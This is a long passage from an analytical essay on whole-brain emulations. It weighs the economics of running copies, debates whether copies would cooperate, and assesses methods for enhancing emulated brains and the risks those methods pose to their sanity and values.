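A legal investigation might take one lawyer ten hours, one to plan it and nine to read documents. Only the reading can be split among copies, so f is 0.9. A thousand copies do the reading in about half a minute, but the planning still takes an hour. The investigation therefore gets only 9.9 times faster, and even a million copies couldn't make it more than ten times faster.

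| Share of the task that can be split | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Faster thinking speeds up the part of the work that adding more copies can't. Ten lawyers running at five times human speed would finish the investigation 26 times faster than one ordinary lawyer, and much faster than a thousand copies running at normal speed.

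Sotala also gives the standard reply to Amdahl, that people with more workers usually take on bigger problems. The thousand lawyers could spend the full nine hours reading and get through a thousand times as many documents. This helps if the extra documents are worth reading, but being able to take on more work may not help a mathematician stuck on one proof.

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time that workers spend communicating. Copies have an unusual advantage in this respect. If the lawyer plans the investigation and then copies herself, all thousand copies remember the plan, so nobody has to brief them. But they still have to report back in words, and somebody has to read the reports.

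Many things besides thinking slow down an economy. Bryan Caplan, the economist who wrote the Econlib review, thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, would keep an emulation economy from doubling every month, the rate Hanson expects. If emulations are bad at any crucial task, people will have to do it at their usual speed.

Copies also make the same mistakes. If the lawyer has misunderstood a statute, a thousand copies of her have misunderstood it too, and asking them to check each other's work won't help. A little statistics shows how quickly the benefit of numbers disappears. Suppose that each worker makes an estimate with error variance σ², and that any two workers' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n estimates gives:

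error variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the variance of the average error falls towards ρσ², so even an unlimited number of workers is only as accurate as 1/ρ independent ones. For example, a large crowd of strangers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would be about as accurate as five independent judges, while a large crowd of copies with a correlation of 0.8 would be about as accurate as 1.25. Nobody can measure the correlation for copies yet, but it would presumably be high for newly made copies and lower for copies that had spent years in different jobs.

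Hanson accepted in 1994 that reduced diversity of thought would hurt large clans of copies in creative trades. He thought standardised workers might have an advantage in fields like contract law, where a clan can build a reputation that covers every member. He later suggested forming teams from different clans, with varied thinking styles and sources of information, and copying the whole team. Its members would already know how to work together. Each team would be diverse, but a thousand copies of it would still tend to overlook the same things.

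### Would copies cooperate better than strangers?

Large groups of self-interested people often fail to pursue a shared goal, because each member gains by leaving the effort to others. Sotala notes that emulated people might cooperate no better than people do now. In that case, copying might even be a disadvantage, since each copy would be poor and the group would still be unable to use its combined wealth.

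Shulman thinks copies could do much better, because he expects them to form "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some people already hold views that would make such sacrifice acceptable. In a survey he cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. To someone with that view, being deleted after an hour's work might seem like forgetting an evening after drinking too much. Others might accept deletion for the same reasons a soldier would die for her country, especially if another copy could carry on their lives.

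He also answers the worry that copies will change their minds as their experiences diverge. The owner can test a saved state exhaustively, and if each copy agrees to be deleted after a short time, none lives long enough to drift from the tested values.

Competition would then favour such groups. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid the rest for computers. A superorganism could also profit from an improved worker without relying much on legal protection. Its members would limit their copying to keep the wage up and spend the profits on further research, whereas ordinary copies of a valuable worker have a reason to keep copying themselves until the wage collapses.

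Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that both evolution and human organisations achieve a good deal of loyalty on small scales, such as a single body or a team, but much less on large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values along with different skills, and detecting and correcting this could take substantial resources. Keeping every copy short-lived avoids the problem, but the group must then rely on one central mind that may be worse at each job than a specialist.

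He also thought that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits. Before copying itself, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and it needn't love the group to accept those terms. The group would need property rights anyway, to protect its members from theft or enslavement by other clans.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Hanson grants that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it easier to share values, and in his book he expects clans to trust their members more than we trust our families or even identical twins. He mainly denies that this would extend to whole civilisations. In 1994 he had guessed that some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly. He also expects too much loyalty to cause problems, with nepotism within clans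 doing more damage than family nepotism does now.

Hanson's argument is stronger when the copies are long-lived. Shulman's best argument is about copies that exist for an hour, which have little time or reason to quarrel. Managers and specialists have to live longer because their value lies in what they have learned, and their interests would diverge. They would probably cooperate like a close family running a firm. Shulman's copies must also be of people who accept deletion, which further narrows the pool of candidates. Caplan expects employers to choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such people might cooperate very well, but they wouldn't necessarily be the ablest available.

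### AI can be copied too

Very little of this applies only to emulations. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman made the superorganism argument about intelligent programs in general. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* likewise concludes that wages would fall with any machines that can take over most human jobs, however they work.

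AI companies already routinely do what emulation owners would do with snapshots. A language model normally starts each new conversation from the same trained network, without fatigue, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The company also doesn't have to persuade a rested person to accept deletion, as an emulation's owner would. Sotala adds that a designed AI might not need boredom built into it. Copies of an AI share blind spots, and Amdahl's law applies to them too, but neither limit gives emulations an advantage.

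AI has two further advantages. Its developers can collect records of what thousands of copies did, train one network on them, and give the result to every copy, which is a workable substitute for merging memories. They can also repeat selection by changing the design and training a hundred more networks if the best of the first hundred isn't good enough, whereas the owner of an unmodified emulation has to wait for an abler person to be born.

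Copied people would have some advantages over copied AI. Each would come with a track record, perhaps thirty years of evidence about one person's judgement and honesty in situations that nobody set up as a test. An emulation with good rules for updating its connections would also learn a job over months, as an employee does. Most language models' connections stay the same between rounds of training, so they rely on notes to retain what they learn in the meantime.

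Human mistakes may also differ from an AI's. The formula for averaging errors implies that a company already running ten thousand copies of one model gains almost nothing from another copy, but could gain a good deal from a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the model's. A living professional can review the work far more cheaply than an emulated one, so an emulation would be worth the cost of its hardware only if the company needed more hours from a particular person than that person could work.

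## What changes to an emulated brain could make it more intelligent?

Making an emulated brain more intelligent requires changing the model, since copying it only produces more of the same mind. Small chemical changes would require the least understanding of the brain, but experiments with drugs suggest that they would help only a little. Adding neurons or replacing whole circuits might help far more, but nobody has made a healthy adult smarter in either way, and engineers who knew how would also know a good deal about building AI.

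### Changing the chemistry

Stimulant drugs affect thinking largely by changing how dopamine and similar chemicals act on neurons. The owner of an emulation could get the same effect by changing a few numbers, such as the strength of the dopamine receptors, if the model includes them. Sotala mentions that an emulation could also mimic neurosurgery and genetic engineering, or remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* describes finer controls that would let engineers make any neuron fire at any moment, decide how much of each chemical it releases, and give it a pattern of receptors that no living cell would have.

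The best evidence on what such changes might achieve comes from healthy people who take drugs meant for narcolepsy or attention disorders. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of adults who had slept normally, most of them in their twenties. They measured the effects in standard deviations of test scores:

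| Drug | Overall effect | Effects on particular abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating items in memory 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 0.21 | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42, inhibitory control 0.27 |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

A gain of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and a gain of 0.21 would move them to the 58th. An earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies with 1,409 participants, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also found small improvements.

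These studies used simple tests of memory and attention, but an employer would care more about hard problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults a puzzle in which they chose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. Each person took all three drugs and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart. People worked harder on the drugs. With methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved items in and out about six more times. But their moves were more random and each added less value, so they found the best solution no more often than on the placebo, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly.

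People who made the most productive moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who made the least productive moves tended to rise above it. This was only one small trial with single doses. If the pattern holds, similar changes to emulations could make them worse, because the people worth scanning are already very good.

A pill reaches the whole brain and wears off within hours, but an engineer working on an emulation could alter one type of receptor in one region, try a hundred different strengths, and undo any change that didn't help. The drug studies therefore probably understate what chemical tweaks could do. But Roberts and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly how these drugs improve thinking, so the engineer wouldn't know which receptors to start with.

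Better targeting might not be enough, either. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh passed a weak electric current through parts of people's brains while they learned new numerical material. Stimulating one area helped people learn but made what they had learned less automatic, while stimulating another area did the opposite.

We would expect trade-offs like this from evolution. If a small chemical change made people smarter without any drawbacks, natural selection would probably have found it. But some of the old drawbacks don't apply to an emulation, which doesn't need food or a head small enough to fit through a birth canal. So the most promising changes may be ones that a living brain couldn't support, such as keeping more neurons active at once or adding more of them.

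### Random changes and selection

An owner who doesn't know which changes help can use trial and error, as Sotala suggests. The owner could make random changes to, say, a thousand copies, keep the best, and repeat the process. The random changes would supply the variation that unmodified copies lack.

This can work even if the average change does harm. Suppose that random changes lower ability by m points on average, that their effects have a standard deviation of s, and that the test has a correlation of r with a change's true effect. The expected gain from keeping the top scorer is:

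gain = r × z × s − m

For a thousand copies, z is about 3.2. Nobody knows the other values, but suppose m and s are both 3 IQ points and r is 0.5. The top scorer would typically be 0.5 × 3.2 × 3 − 3 = 1.8 points better than the original. Ten rounds would add 18 points if useful changes were as easy to find in the last round as in the first. With a poorer test, where r is 0.2, the top scorer would typically be about a point worse than the original, and the owner would have to notice this and try again.

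On today's hardware, even the successful version would be very expensive. Testing a thousand copies for a 40-hour week takes 40,000 hours of thought. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, each round would cost $320 million to $1.6 billion. Running all the copies at once would take 20 million H100s, or about half of the world's AI chips. A week is also a short time to judge whether someone has become a better scientist. An owner who relied on a shorter test might end up with an emulation that had improved at short tests but not at science.

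Emulations have one large advantage as experimental subjects, which is that copies of one person start out identical, with the same education and the same night's sleep. People differ so much that a trial comparing two separate groups would need about 1,100 people in each to reliably detect an effect as small as modafinil's. The copies' behaviour would still diverge by chance, so researchers would have to run each test several times, but probably far fewer than a thousand.

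Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that brains are too fragile for a search through random changes to get far. Critics reply that brains are surprisingly sturdy, since people can function after a stroke or even after surgeons have removed half of the cortex. Sturdiness does help a search, because many altered copies would still be sane enough to test, but a brain that tolerates a change doesn't necessarily benefit from it. In September 2026 a Stanford team described mice that grew up without most of their cortex. They moved so well that an observer couldn't have told anything was missing, yet they did badly on memory tasks. A brain can evidently look normal after losing a great deal and still perform worse at the things an owner would want to improve.

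A human emulation has about 170 trillion synapses, and random changes to individual ones would mostly be noise. It would make more sense for the owner to vary a much smaller number of shared properties, such as how easily a given type of cell fires. In evolution, mutations were an even better source of changes because genes affect how a brain grows, so a single mutation can enlarge a region and change its wiring at the same time. But an emulation of an adult has finished growing, and the models people have proposed so far don't include growth.

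The owner could use the method that trains AI systems instead of guessing at random. This method calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the score, then adjusts all the connections together. Modellers used a similar method on a small scale to train the vision model in Eon's virtual fly. Training a whole human emulation this way would take an enormous amount of computation, and the owner would still need a score that measured general intelligence. The training would also make the emulation less like the person and more like an AI that started with a human brain's wiring.

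### Would a bigger brain be a smarter one?

An emulated brain isn't limited by the size of a skull, so its owner could add as many neurons as the hardware can hold. Sotala points out that brain size correlates with intelligence in rats and people, and across species, and suggests that extra parallel computing power might act like a larger working memory.

The largest single study is Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. They used MRI scans and up to four thinking tests from 18,426 British adults aged 44 to 81. After correcting for age and sex, they found a correlation of 0.276 between total brain volume and general intelligence. The average brain had a volume of 1,167,674 cubic millimetres, with a standard deviation of 110,960. Doubling the average brain would therefore add:

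1,167,674 ÷ 110,960 = 10.5 standard deviations of volume

10.5 × 0.276 = 2.9 standard deviations of intelligence

On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is a gain of 44 points. An employer could gain about as much by giving several thousand people a good test and scanning the top scorer. Doing both would bring a person who started at 145 to 189.

Other studies give different correlations, and the answer changes with them:

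| Correlation | Source of the correlation | Naive gain from doubling (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | A large study of problem-solving ability | 30 |
| 0.24 | 148 samples with over 8,000 people | 38 |
| 0.276 | UK Biobank | 44 |
| 0.31 | The same pooled data, healthy adults only | 49 |
| 0.39 | Only the studies with better intelligence tests | 62 |

The first of these comes from *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, which also suggests that older estimates may have been too high because researchers published strong correlations more often than weak ones. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives the other four. The Biobank figure for the spread of brain volume mixes men and women, although the correlation corrects for sex. Using the spread within each sex would raise the 44-point figure to about 53.

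None of these numbers is a good prediction, partly because the calculation goes far beyond the data. Cox and colleagues removed anyone more than four standard deviations from the average, so the largest brain they could have included was about 38% bigger than average. A straight line that fits people within that range may not fit a brain twice the average size.

The rule also fails to predict how men and women compare. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 standard deviations, so by the same slope men should average about 6 IQ points higher, but researchers find little or no difference in average intelligence. Differences in how brains are organised apparently compensate for size. Since the rule fails for such an ordinary difference in size, there is no reason to trust it for a brain twice the normal size.

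Brain volume also accounts for only about 8% of the variation in intelligence (0.276 squared), and the correlation doesn't show that greater volume causes higher intelligence. Some genes influence both, and they might raise intelligence by improving the brain's wiring and enlarge the brain only as a side effect. Ageing, which shrinks the brain, is a less likely explanation because the correlation was almost as strong in the younger half of the sample (0.29) as in the older half (0.31).

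Even if volume did matter, an engineer would have to decide which regions to enlarge. Cox and colleagues found that the volume of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and from the cortex, correlated with intelligence at about 0.25, almost as high as the whole brain's volume did. The correlation was about 0.2 for parts of the frontal lobes and only 0.07 to 0.1 for the parietal regions. These regions tend to be large or small together, so the engineer couldn't tell from these correlations which one to expand.

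The people with big brains also grew them as children and then spent decades learning with them, whereas an emulation's owner would be adding blank neurons to an adult brain. Doubling the neurons and synapses would double the memory needed and raise the central estimate of the cost of running an emulation from $40,000 to $80,000 an hour.

### What grafts in animals show

Experiments that put human brain cells into rodents provide more direct evidence. The most encouraging result for enhancement came in 2013 from Han and colleagues, who transplanted human glial progenitor cells into newborn mice. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the human cells grew into astrocytes, a type of glia that is much larger in people than in mice. The adult mice's synapses strengthened more readily, and the mice learned faster in a maze, in a test of remembering where objects had been, and in two tests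 of learning to fear a place or a sound. Mice given mouse glia did not improve, so the benefit came from the cells being human.

These mice had intact brains and became better learners than normal, which is the kind of result an emulation's owner would want. But the human astrocytes made the mice slightly more like people, who already have them, so the experiment gives little idea of what would take a person beyond the human range. Learning a maze or a fear faster is also quite different from reasoning better. And most proposed emulations would model neurons and leave out glia, including astrocytes, so an engineer would have to imitate the effect indirectly, perhaps by making the model's synapses change more easily.

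The 2026 Stanford experiment replaced neurons, and on a far larger scale. NEPM's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that Sergiu Pașca's team bred mice missing most of their cortex, about 14 million neurons, and filled the gap with about 4 million human neurons grown in the laboratory. According to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*, human tissue made up over 90% of the cortex by volume after about three months, and some of its fibres had reached the spinal cord.

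In the team's cognitive tests, the mice with human cells did better on memory tasks and got on better with other mice than the mice with the gap still empty. Pașca said that the human cells were "perhaps contributing" to restoring the lost abilities. This is a repair, and neither report says that the mice outperformed ordinary ones. The results also don't show that one human neuron can do the work of three or four mouse neurons, since the rest of the mouse's brain had already learned to manage surprisingly well without a cortex. The human cells also brought a human vulnerability to low oxygen. After a period without enough of it, the mice with grafts had trouble walking, while ordinary mice recovered.

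The hardest part was getting the new cells to connect. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, and in earlier attempts the mouse's own cells had made most of the connections before the human ones were ready. Pașca's team solved this by removing the competing mouse cells. Even then, the human cells didn't form the layers of a normal cortex, which Pașca said was because they couldn't tell up from down.

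Pașca's group showed in rats that human tissue could join a brain that still had its own cortex. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) describe putting small clumps of human neurons into rat pups. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists grow human brain cells in rats to study diseases* (2022) reports that the clumps grew to fill a third of a hemisphere, formed working connections and could influence the rats' behaviour. Pașca said that the rats otherwise behaved normally.

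In all three experiments, the cells went into newborn animals, whose brains were still forming connections. The first human emulation would probably be a copy of an adult, whose brain already works without the new neurons and has no obvious place for them. Software would remove some of the obstacles. Simulated tissue needs no blood supply, the immune system can't reject it, and an engineer can connect any neuron to any other without threading a fibre through a living brain. The engineer could also copy an existing patch of the person's cortex, so that the new neurons were already arranged in the proper layers.

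Somebody would still have to choose the new cortex's connections or let the brain form them itself. Letting the brain form them would require good update rules, and possibly a return to the flexibility of early childhood. If the new cortex took as long to educate as a child's, a twenty-year education run at five times real time would take four calendar years. The hardware would cost at least $1.4 billion, before allowing for the larger brain. The owner would pay this only once, but would be risking it on an untested brain.

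### Links to software and other minds

People get information into computers slowly, by typing, speaking or pointing, and an emulation with a simulated keyboard would be no faster. The emulation's owner could instead connect some of its neurons directly to a program, so that a certain pattern of firing triggered a calculation and the answer came back as firing in other neurons. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that if the link were fast and reliable enough, it would make more sense to measure the ability of the combined system than the emulation's alone. Sotala mentions a version for living people, an "exocortex" that connects to the brain and gradually takes over some of its work.

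The program has to send signals that the brain can use, which is difficult because each brain learns its own way of representing things, and nobody can read or write an abstract thought in that form. The two halves of a normal brain exchange signals through roughly 200 million fibres, which shows that a very wide link between brain tissues can work. But they have been connected since before birth and learned to use each other's signals as they grew.

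Two copies of the same emulation might find it easier to communicate, because they start out representing everything in exactly the same way. An engineer could connect each neuron in one to its counterpart in the other. But the copies have nothing to tell each other until they acquire different knowledge, and as they do, they also come to represent it differently. Keeping the link open from the start might keep their representations aligned, or it might confuse both of them.

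It is also unclear how much a direct link would add. A person with a search engine and a good AI model already has access to most of what it could provide, and the slow part is often deciding what to ask and understanding the answer. A direct link would help most with work that involves thousands of quick exchanges, such as exploring a large dataset. If the program does most of the hard thinking, a customer may prefer to buy it without the emulation.

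### Replacing whole circuits

The most ambitious change would be to replace a circuit with a better algorithm. The possible gains are very large for well-defined problems. Sotala cites an American government advisory council's report on a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. If the brain does some of its work as inefficiently as the 1988 programs did, that work could be made much more efficient.

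Sotala also expects specialised circuits to outperform general ones. He describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would process computer code as the visual cortex processes objects. Just as the visual cortex effortlessly recognises a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, a codic cortex would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure. A programmer with one might notice bugs at a glance.

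To replace a circuit with a better one, engineers need to know what it does and how the rest of the brain uses its output. Copying a region's behaviour with a trained network is easier, but that only reduces the computing power needed to run it. Improving the region requires changing the signals it sends to its neighbours, which have adapted to the old ones. If the visual cortex suddenly sent twice as much detail, the regions that receive its signals might treat most of it as noise until they adapted.

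Even a perfect replacement might not help much with the task as a whole. A physicist who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would work slightly faster but probably wouldn't have deeper insights. The abilities that would matter most, such as noticing that an approach is wrong or finding a useful analogy, don't belong to any region that engineers know how to isolate, and no one has a better algorithm for them that could be connected to a brain.

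### Hanson and his critics

Hanson expects owners to find a limited number of useful tweaks, each of modest value. He thinks brains are so complex and poorly understood that random changes will nearly always do harm, and that nobody will know enough to choose good ones. His book allows for about a thousand tweaks, but he can't mean that their gains simply add up, because a thousand improvements the size of modafinil's would come to 120 standard deviations. Many of the tweaks would presumably overlap, or suit only particular people or jobs.

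People could copy a brain perfectly and still have no idea how to improve it, because copying requires only rules for the brain's parts, and those rules don't reveal which changes would make the whole more intelligent. Some of his critics find this odd, as if a mechanic could reproduce a car without knowing how it worked. Their better argument is that emulations would end this ignorance. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* describes a scenario in which researchers run anything from tens of thousands to billions of inexpensive experiments on simulated tissue and quickly learn how the brain's structure produces its abilities.

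The cost of those experiments depends on how much of the brain each one has to simulate. A billion experiments that each lasted one second would take about 278,000 hours. Running them on a simple model of a patch of cortex with 100,000 neurons, like the one used to test simulators, might cost around $150,000, while running them on a whole human emulation would cost $2 billion to $11 billion. Researchers could therefore learn a lot about small circuits cheaply. But a patch of cortex isn't intelligent, so they would have to run whole brains, for much longer than a second, to find out whether a change improved an emulation's thinking.

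Hanson is probably right about the first few years, when owners would have little to guide them except drugs and brain stimulation. His claim becomes harder to defend as experiments accumulate and computing gets cheaper. He reportedly isn't very confident that selection would fail to raise emulations' intelligence, and mainly doubts that it would transform their society. The evidence doesn't rule out this more cautious position, since the gains shown in healthy animals are small and the large gains are only extrapolations.

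Sotala adds that programmers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. Yudkowsky has likewise long argued that evolution didn't make the brain for anyone to edit. This difference between brains and AI looks smaller now than it did in 2012, because nobody designed the inside of a large language model either. A developer who wants to make a finished network smarter by adjusting particular connections faces much the same problem as an emulation's owner.

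The developer can get round it by training a new network with a better design. To do the same for an emulation, somebody would have to simulate how genes build a brain and then raise the resulting child. Whether the ability to start again lets AI improve indefinitely depends on how much it gains from more computing power.

### Easy to change, or still an emulation?

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* assumes that emulations would be very easy to improve and asks what an employer, "The Boss", would do with them. The Boss wants more output per chip, complete attention to the job, and fast connections to other software. The Boss would also prefer workers who are not legally or morally persons, so that it can switch them on and off without trouble from regulators or protesters. Each aim is a reason to alter the emulation, by removing a region that does nothing useful or changing what gives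 it pleasure. After enough changes, the result is brain-inspired AI, so an economy of emulated people would be replaced almost as soon as it began.

Emulations altered enough to keep improving would stop being emulations. If they are hard to alter, they keep their human organisation but stay near the human level of ability. Their owners can still run them faster and make more copies, but the quality of their thinking remains roughly that of the best person scanned.

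Moderate improvements partly avoid the dilemma. Changing the strength of a few types of receptor doesn't turn a person into something else, any more than drinking coffee does. If an owner could add 20 or 30 IQ points this way, the emulation would still have the original person's memories and nearly all of their wiring. If that person was exceptionally able, the emulation might be more capable than any human who has ever lived. The dilemma applies with full force only to much larger improvements, which would probably require new tissue or replaced circuits.

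Which changes are made also depends on who makes them. A company that sells legal research has no reason to keep an emulated worker's childhood memories if they take up expensive hardware. An emulated person who controls her own code might want to be cleverer, but she would presumably turn down an improvement that meant losing those memories. She would remain an emulation for longer and would probably be less productive than the company's version. If the two competed for the same work, she would be under pressure to accept changes she would otherwise refuse.

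## Would an upgraded emulation keep its sanity and its values?

A modest upgrade would probably leave an emulation sane, at least at first. Larger upgrades would be riskier, and the obvious safeguard is to test altered copies before relying on them. Such testing could take years, even if computing became very cheap. Retraining an AI built from scratch can also change its behaviour in ways its developers never intended, but they can usually look for the damage and correct it at far less expense.

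An emulation could lose its sanity or change its values for four main reasons:

- The original emulation contains errors, probably in its update rules, that show up only as it learns.
- An upgrade affects parts of the mind that the engineers meant to leave alone.
- The emulation edits its own motives.
- It lives for a very long time, or in conditions that no person has ever experienced.

Copying errors and long lives can harm even an emulation without upgrades. So if an upgraded copy breaks down after three years, its engineers won't immediately know whether the upgrade was the cause.

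### How easily do people change?

Small chemical disturbances can change people a great deal. A few nights without sleep can cause paranoia or hallucinations in a healthy person. Antidepressants help many people, but they leave some feeling emotionally blunted and make a few manic. The changes can also be subtle. One person who took escitalopram reported more energy and a better mood, but also a new stubbornness that kept leading to pointless arguments. This person doubted that someone less introspective would have noticed the stubbornness.

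Brain injuries can change people too. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of the brain of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, and his friends said afterwards that he was "no longer Gage". He later drove stagecoaches in Chile, so he must have recovered a good deal.

Yet people can lose much of their brain and remain themselves. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. In 1997, doctors at Johns Hopkins reviewed 58 such operations and were struck by how well the children had kept their memories, personalities and sense of humour.

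A likely explanation is that surgery leaves the remaining neurons working by the same rules, whereas a drug or lack of sleep changes those rules throughout the brain. If so, an emulation could probably tolerate a scan that missed some neurons. It would be much less tolerant of errors in the rules, because an engineer who gets one common type of synapse slightly wrong repeats the error trillions of times. Wrong rules might even push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach and that psychiatrists have no experience of treating. This could happen if the model left out a chemical that stops connections from strengthening indefinitely.

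*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates the risk of distorted or alien values as much higher for emulation than for the other methods it considers. Engineers can check a simulated neuron's spikes against a recording, but they have no similar reference for the slow processes of learning. If the scan destroyed the person's brain, they also can't compare the emulation with how she would have developed.

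### Scaling up a bird

Even a perfect emulation might not survive being improved. In his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky predicted that it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or graft jet engines onto one.

He reasons that evolution has tested brains only under the conditions our ancestors' brains faced. A brain copes well with the death of a single neuron because neurons die all the time, but it has never had to cope with a frontal cortex twice the usual size. Each part has also adapted to the other parts as they are, so changing one can upset the rest. His main example of how small a change can do this is psychosis. According to one leading hypothesis, too much dopamine in one place can make an ordinary student believe that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy.

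Yudkowsky's other example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome have a smaller cortex at the back of the brain, but their frontal lobes are close to normal size. They are often talkative and extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers, but they struggle with shapes and arithmetic. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in suggesting that signals from the frontal lobes dominate because the rest of the cortex is too small to balance them. If so, an engineer who enlarged only the frontal cortex of an emulation might produce something similar. But the evidence is weak. People with Williams syndrome may talk and socialise so much because those are the things they can practise, and the missing genes may affect much more than the sizes of brain regions.

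Several upgrades in a row would be more dangerous than one. If each had a 90% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all six in a series did no harm would be 53%. Yudkowsky expects the odds to get worse with each upgrade, because every change takes the brain further from the conditions it can tolerate.

Hanson replied that some changes keep everything in proportion. Running all the parts of a brain faster by the same factor should work, and adding neurons equally everywhere might work too. A brain learns partly by linking events that happen close together in time, so a sped-up brain in a slow world might fail to connect a cause with its effect, but its owner can put it in a virtual world that runs at the same speed. Adding neurons is less certain to work, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons.

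Critics also point out that evolution favours bodies made of fairly separate parts. Surgeons can transplant kidneys, for example, even though we didn't evolve to receive them. But a kidney interacts with the rest of the body in much simpler ways than the frontal cortex does with the rest of the brain.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against changes that go well beyond the human range. People's brains already vary considerably in size and chemistry, and most people are sane, so moving an emulation from one ordinary human setting to another would probably do little harm. He thinks a superintelligent AI might manage larger changes, altering one part of a brain while also adjusting the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those five. But anyone with a superintelligent AI wouldn't need an emulation to compete with AI.

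### Changing what you want

An emulation that can edit its own brain can make itself happy without improving anything. *Wireheading* is the usual name for a mind altering itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. In Sotala's example, an emulation distressed by its friends' deaths gets rid of the distress by making itself believe they are still alive. It may then see no reason to undo the change, because as far as it can tell nothing is wrong.

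Someone could edit themselves into permanent bliss without wanting it at the start. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a person who finds the idea unappealing but, after a bad day, edits her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Once she is slightly happier, she minds the idea less and makes another small change.

A company that owned an emulation could prevent this by keeping control of the editing tools, but it might make motivational changes of its own, such as removing boredom to get more work done. Boredom helps a scientist notice when she has spent too long on an idea that isn't working, so an emulation that never got bored might work diligently without producing anything useful.

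Requiring a person's consent isn't enough, because the answer can depend on which version of the person gives it. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted deep in his brain. The stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he ran up debts. Without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. While the stimulation was off, the doctors asked him what he wanted, and he chose to live with it on, in a psychiatric hospital. They had a clear-headed version of him to ask, but after several upgrades to an emulation, it may be hard to say which version is clear-headed.

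Sotala mentions that a digital mind might try to prove mathematically that a change would preserve its goals. The proof would require a precise statement of those goals. Nobody can state a person's goals that precisely, so emulations would have to rely on testing instead.

### Very long lives

Hanson expects emulations to deteriorate even if nobody modifies them. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, summarises his view that complex adaptive systems become inflexible over time. As an emulation gains experience, its mind becomes more fragile and less able to learn new skills, until it can no longer earn enough to pay for its hardware. It then stops running, or retires on its savings and runs very slowly to save money.

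He estimates that productivity peaks at a subjective age of around 50. An emulation scanned at 30 would reach that age in four calendar years if it ran at five times real time, or in about a week at the thousandfold speed Hanson expects.

Old people do find it harder to learn, but their brains are also deteriorating physically, which an emulation's brain needn't do. Nobody has ever had both 150 years of experience and healthy young neurons, so it is hard to know how much of the decline comes from experience itself. If Hanson is right, an owner can always go back to a younger snapshot, but the emulation loses everything it has learned since. That would suit the owner of an emulated lawyer quite well, but the loss would be a serious obstacle for an emulation meant to spend centuries of subjective time improving itself.

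Isolation might be a problem much sooner. If an emulation running at five times real time asks a living colleague a question and the answer takes an hour, the emulation waits five hours. It could pause itself while it waits, but then it would lose much of the benefit of being fast. A better solution is to run a group of emulations together at the same speed, since people lived in small bands for most of their history and stayed sane. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour each, running thirty emulations would cost $1.2 million an hour.

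### Alter, test and restore

The main reply to these worries is Shulman and Sotala's method, which is to test changes on copies by trial and error. If an altered copy goes mad, its owner still has the original and can try something else. This would be a very large advantage over ordinary medicine, because doctors can't restore a patient's brain to an earlier state.

Shulman expected most changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. He proposed finding the exceptions with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. He also thought some useful changes would depend on the quirks of one person's brain, so an owner might have to repeat the search for each person.

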